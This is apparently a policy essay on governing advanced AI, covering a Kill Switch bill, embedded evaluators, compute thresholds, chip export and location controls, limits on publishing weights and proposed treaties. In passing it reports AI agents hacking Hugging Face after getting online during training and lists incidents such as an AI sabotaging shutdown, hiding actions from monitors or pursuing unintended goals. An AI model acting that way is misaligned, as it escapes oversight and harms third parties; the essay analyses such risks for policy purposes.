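Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch bill on 23 July 2026 and cited the OpenAI incident. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The bill would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down completely. After a listed incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

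Companies would have to report four kinds of event:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring or from a shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

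None of these count if they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". That seems to exclude every hacking test that went wrong in 2026, but there are two arguments against this reading. The bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which arguably doesn't describe agents loose on the internet, and OpenAI's agents first got online during training, not testing. Even if those arguments hold, the bill might not cover the internal model behind most of the intrusion, because it was not offered to customers.

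Rep. Ted Lieu said Congress should pass the bill this year because closed models are already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), but his reporting rule would probably not cover those hacks. Congress could fix this by removing the rule's exemption for any test that affects someone outside the test.

The shutdown requirement would not have helped much in July either. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time, but the people able to do so didn't understand what was happening. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a broader objection in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and then stop competing to be safer. This is a fair warning about a rule that requires only an off switch, but it is less convincing against reporting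 rules, which would let outsiders compare companies.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January. The original version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules.

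### Assessors inside the companies

A regulator that relies on a company's reports learns only what the company has noticed and chosen to classify as an incident. Assessors who work inside the company can look for incidents themselves. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the METR staff's reports but can't veto the reports.

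OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access could fix a weakness in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood Research would examine. An assessor who is already on site has a better chance of learning what happened before and after those dates. But the comparison with banks is too generous, because a bank can't send its examiner away. The examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

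### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require this kind of scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He would let the government block a training run that it considered too risky. He opposes a general pause, but would make a company with a much stronger new model wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

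The waiting period would give staff time to study a model before it starts shaping its successor and could pass on a hidden fault. It would also shrink the leaders' lead. Open-weight developers trail by three to seven months, and if they didn't also wait, a 90-day delay could close much of that gap. The effect would be smaller if those developers depend on copying the leaders' models, because they would slow down too.

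Within hours of Amodei's proposals, OpenAI suggested shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before a model passed each set level of capability. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce this and what governments would do.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. This is regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Strict rules could protect Anthropic's position because it can pay for assessors and lawyers and withstand months of delay, which a new competitor may not be able to do.

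One reply is that the duties can start at a size few companies reach, as they do in SB 53 and the Kill Switch bill. The waiting period would also mainly affect the developer with the strongest model. Without common rules, a careful company falls behind careless competitors. OpenAI says that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

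That answers the general charge well, but capture can also happen in the details. OpenAI wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't check the ones OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code. Companies would have great influence over a limit they measured themselves. Assessors with legal powers and their own tests would be harder to capture.

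### Developers below the thresholds

All of these rules depend on a regulator being able to identify, inspect and fine the developer, and most use the cost or size of training to decide whom they cover. A capable model can fall below these thresholds. Kimi K2.5 scored well above GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that training it took about a seventeenth of the computation that SB 53 sets as its threshold, and less than the 10 trillion trillion operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The final run cost roughly a tenth of the $100 million at which the Kill Switch bill applies.

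Regulators could lower the thresholds. The EU can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and the Kill Switch bill requires the Secretary to update its definitions every year. But lower thresholds would cover many more developers, including some in countries that would ignore an American or European order.

Thresholds for developers don't cover people who run a model that someone else trained. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Someone could then download such a model, rent a few servers and repeat the hacking test without a sandbox. The Kill Switch bill exempts personal and non-commercial use, so this person would not have to report anything, and the authorities might not know to look for them until after an attack.

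## Controls on compute and on releasing weights

Someone who runs a downloaded model without a sandbox may not have to report this to any regulator, but still needs hardware that can run the model. Governments can therefore act when somebody acquires the hardware and when a developer decides whether to publish the weights.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, and one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments have more control over compute, because it comes from physical objects. They give four reasons:

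- **Detection:** training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power.
- **Exclusion:** a seller or a government can keep a chip from a particular buyer.
- **Measurement:** officials can count computing power and check the figures that companies report.
- **Few suppliers:** a handful of firms dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the machines that print the circuits.

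Smaller clusters of chips are harder to detect. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. Sixteen chips need about 22 kilowatts, no more than a powerful car charger uses.

Sastry and colleagues describe many ways to use this control, from an international register of chips to training runs that need several parties' consent, but they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable. Mickens and colleagues want a rule requiring a container like Guillotine. Inspectors could enforce that rule far more easily in large data centres than everywhere that holds a copy of the weights.

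### Reporting thresholds

The mildest measure requires developers to report large training runs to the government. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report training runs that used more than 100 trillion trillion operations, as well as very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the main thresholds are now in California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

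Officials can check a company's report against physical evidence such as power use. If a company reported a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, which needs about 2,000 chips, but was drawing enough power for 100,000 chips, it would have to explain the difference.

But these thresholds miss people who run or modify someone else's model. Training Kimi K2.5 on another 100 million tokens would take only about one five-millionth of the operations needed to reach California's threshold.

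### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the rules keep changing. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of new controls on chips and on certain closed model weights (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced it.

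In December 2025, the administration approved sales of some advanced chips to China, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). A month later, the bureau stopped refusing such sales by default and began to judge each application separately. One of its conditions, set out in the Federal Register, is that a seller may ship China no more than half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers.

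Congress wants to tighten the rules again. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that in early December 2026 its leaders agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- **The Match Act** would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China, including by Dutch and Japanese companies.
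- **The Chip Security Act** would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring the stock.

Nvidia had by then stopped selling China the H200, the best chip it was allowed to send there.

Export controls can reduce the number of actors able to train a leading model. But they restrict buyers by country rather than by how carefully those buyers run their systems, so an American company with no sandbox can buy as many chips as it can afford.

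### Smuggling and chips that report their location

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. He added that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

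Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shipments of a few chips to 10,000, often through a shell company in a third country. It cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At about $31,000 per chip, that would be about 32,000 chips, enough to repeat the training run for Kimi K2.5 in less than a week if they were in one cluster.

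The bureau has few people to investigate such cases, so supporters of the Chip Security Act want the chips to include a way to check their location remotely. In the most popular method, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China.

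A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic can cause delays too. If a chip stops replying altogether, officials know to look for it but don't know where.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's security mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since weakened that objection. It first planned to offer location checks as an optional update, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. On 30 November 2026, it said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold.

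The customers in Nvidia's scheme have a reason to cooperate, but smugglers don't. Buyers may also distrust the feature. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such tools could give Americans secret access to Chinese systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. Even a perfect location check would not show what model a chip was running or whether anyone was containing it.

### Identity checks on people who rent chips

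Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of chips.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) set out a rule requiring exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them out this way. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

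The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. An older White House estimate, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, supports that figure. It equates 26.9 million units to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 units per chip.

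If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, 750 chips could train a model like Kimi K2.5 from scratch in about seven months. Their memory could also hold 38 copies of Kimi K3's weights. A customer that stayed just under the threshold could therefore run a very capable open-weight model on a large scale.

To enforce the rule, the bureau expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

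These checks cover where a customer is headquartered but not whether it uses a sandbox, so a careless French or American company would pass. However, once cloud companies routinely verify who their large customers are, a government could add safety questions without building a new system.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed legislation. The AI Overwatch Act contains provisions on remote access, so Congress may soon settle the question.

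### Limits on publishing weights

Controls on hardware can't recover a model that people have already downloaded. Some proposals therefore apply before publication, when one developer still has the only copies.

**Testing before publication.** For an open-weight model, testers have to consider what it could do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff trained the model to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test models that pose systemic risk, including open-weight ones.

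Testers can only guess how much better other people will get at using a model, and if they guess wrong, the developer can't recall weights it has already published. Testing also achieves little unless somebody is willing to withhold a model that fails.

**Removing dangerous training data.** A user can train away a model's refusals fairly easily, but it is harder to teach the model knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material relevant to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material and did no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find such information for itself.

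The method suits biology better than hacking because facts about a pathogen are a small part of what a model learns. Skill at finding software flaws comes from general programming ability, so a developer who removed that skill would also remove much of what customers want.

**Licensing.** Developers often attach conditions to their weights, such as a ban on illegal use. A court can enforce these conditions against an identifiable company, but they do not stop an anonymous user. A government could go further and require developers to get a licence before publishing a model above some level of capability. This would partly remedy the unilateralist's curse, because the developer most convinced that publication was safe could no longer decide alone.

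American policy has moved away from controlling weights. The January 2025 framework controlled exports of some closed weights but not published ones, and the November 2026 rule removed that control. An American licence would also miss the main source of the problem, because the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. It could reduce the number of American models available without affecting the Chinese ones.

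### The case against these controls

Critics say chip controls help competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the three bills with a 1998 law he voted for that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He sees the same thing happening with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

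Those figures count chips, not computing power, and Huawei might have grown anyway. When Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy them. Still, the argument should worry people who want to control compute for safety, because their plans depend on a few cooperating suppliers. If controls push buyers towards chips from a country that won't take part, later controls will cover less of the chip supply.

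Restricting open weights would also hinder research. Outsiders can study an open-weight model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and test it without the developer's permission. Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.2 to study whether agents could spread across household devices, and Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to show how quickly someone can use a security fix to build an attack. Developers could give approved researchers access to closed models instead, but they would then choose who investigates their models.

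These controls would reduce privacy in two ways. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, and it would lose that protection if open models were unavailable. Identity checks and monitoring of cloud customers would also create records that governments could misuse and thieves could steal. Sastry and colleagues recommend technical methods that check how somebody uses compute without revealing the data, though some of these still need basic research.

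These controls can also concentrate power. If only licensed companies may train or publish capable models, those companies and the officials who license them gain great influence over everyone else. Sastry and colleagues list this among the main risks of controlling compute. They suggest limiting controls to industrial-scale computing, reviewing them regularly, and using them only for dangers that must be addressed before harm occurs.

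These objections matter less the more dangerous a model is. A model that helps people write emails does not justify controls with these drawbacks. The case for controls is much stronger if a model could help a novice cause an epidemic, because one of the main benefits of openness is that people can find and correct mistakes afterwards, and that is worth little if the first mistake kills millions.

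### A draft treaty with a cap on unmonitored chips

One country's controls leave everyone else free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

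They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their draft agreement is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It has three main limits:

- **Training:** a ban on runs above one trillion trillion operations, with approval and monitoring for runs above a hundredth of that.
- **Hardware:** no more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 of them cost about $500,000.
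- **Research:** restrictions on work that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify.

The hardware cap is strict enough to stop people from training large models in secret. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit and 29 years to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5.

But Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, the same 16 chips could match the capability of today's largest permitted run in about 67 days. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware, because otherwise inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers.

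The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could verify the other's compliance independently. Their intelligence agencies would help locate existing chips, and inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored facilities. Governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to check compliance with the limits on research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

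A country that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the tools to make them, and could face sanctions. If it still tried to build a superintelligence, members could escalate to disrupting the project in other ways. The draft does not specify these but compares them with past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Such interventions have included military attacks, so the agreement would carry some risk of war.

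Its larger gap concerns models that already exist. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.2 would fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips, so a group under the cap could run it without inspection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan focuses on training, and say governments would need more invasive controls if people had already trained an AI that was catastrophically dangerous to run. This is their main reason for wanting to stop early.

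They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. Some legislators want to go in this direction, though. In September 2026, Alex Sobel in the British Parliament and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar in the US Congress introduced bills to ban the development of superintelligence.

### Other international proposals

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes that a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency verify compliance with a limit on computation. Chips would report how much computation they did to the agency and to whoever was responsible for them. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved. Member countries would get technical help, and export controls would keep the best hardware from countries that didn't join.

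This would need less intelligence work than MIRI's plan, because the hardware would do much of the reporting. But it would take longer to become effective, because chips already in use don't have the reporting system, and nobody can add it to a chip without knowing where the chip is. Scher and colleagues want to find the existing chips first for the same reason.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies more on rivalry. Each government would track chips and guard weights out of its own interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, as it does with nuclear material. States would watch one another through their own intelligence services instead of an international agency. A state that raced for dominance would face the threat of sabotage by its rivals.

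That arrangement needs no treaty, but it depends on governments correctly judging what each other are doing. A large data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers, so a government might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Better tools for checking what chips are doing would make almost any of these agreements easier to reach, but governments would still have to negotiate who may inspect whose data centres and what happens to a country that refuses.

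Britain's proposal is broader. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could bring in the countries that matter most. But the G20 has no inspectors and can't punish anyone. Unless the compact creates new powers, its members would have to arrange the checks themselves, and a country could stay out with few consequences.

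### Who each measure would reach

The actors who might run a dangerous model range from a company with 100,000 chips to a person with a gaming computer. In the table, a small private cluster means up to 16 advanced chips that one group owns, and the home computer runs weights its owner has already downloaded.

| Measure | Large data centre | Rented cloud machines | Small private cluster | Home computer |
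| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reporting thresholds | Yes, for large training runs | Yes, for large training runs | No | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Only if it rents out its chips | Yes, above the threshold | No | No |
| Export controls | In restricted countries | Since November 2026, above about 750 chips | In restricted countries, unless somebody smuggles the chips | Hardly at all |
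| Chips that report their location | Yes | Yes, but they locate the machine, not the customer | Yes, if the chips have the feature and keep replying | No |
| Testing, data removal or licensing before publication | Only if it lacks a model of its own | For future models | For future models | Not for weights it already has |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes | Yes, in monitored facilities | Research limits only | No |
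| *Keep the Future Human* | Yes | Yes | Only if its chips report their use | No |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Yes | Partly | Partly, by tracking its chips | No |
| Manchester Compact | If its government joins | If its government joins | Unlikely | No |

The measures work best against the actors with the most computing power. Home computers can't train a leading model or run the largest open-weight ones, so the measures are more useful than the empty last column suggests.

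Controls on publishing a model's weights are unusual because they could protect against small actors without anyone having to find those actors. If a developer never publishes the weights of a dangerous model, a home user can't download them. But this protection ends as soon as any developer publishes the weights of a comparable model.

### The cost of closing the last gap

To enforce these controls on home computers, a government would have to know what people run on them. It could require software that scans each computer for forbidden models, or chips that run only officially approved programs. Either measure would have to cover private homes and be impossible for people to switch off.

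Even a very accurate scanner for dangerous models would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 100 million home computers could run a dangerous model and 100 of them did. A scanner that caught 99% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would produce 99 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones. The police would have to search about 1,000 homes for each real case. The people they most wanted to find would also be the most likely to keep their computers from being scanned.

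A chip that ran only approved models would make those searches unnecessary, but whoever controlled the approved list could decide what everyone else was allowed to compute. A government could use that power against political opponents as easily as against dangerous AI.

Few people who work on these policies think it would be worth extending controls to small-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues would exempt it altogether. Scher and colleagues, who consider superintelligence a threat to human survival, doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". A central part of Toner's case against relying on nonproliferation is that governments would have to watch a growing number of people.

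Bostrom comes closest to accepting the drawbacks of surveillance, but only for a world in which individuals could easily cause mass destruction. Refusing surveillance there could lead to more deaths than accepting it. But an oppressive government with such a surveillance system might be very hard to remove.

Scher and colleagues respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reason to compare the dangers of controls with the dangers of having none, but the argument will persuade only people who think somebody could soon build such a system.

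Under their plan, governments would monitor perhaps tens of thousands of researchers and forbid some of their work to keep home computers from ever becoming dangerous. This is far less intrusive than scanning 100 million computers, but it would have to succeed in every country with capable researchers for as long as the halt lasted.
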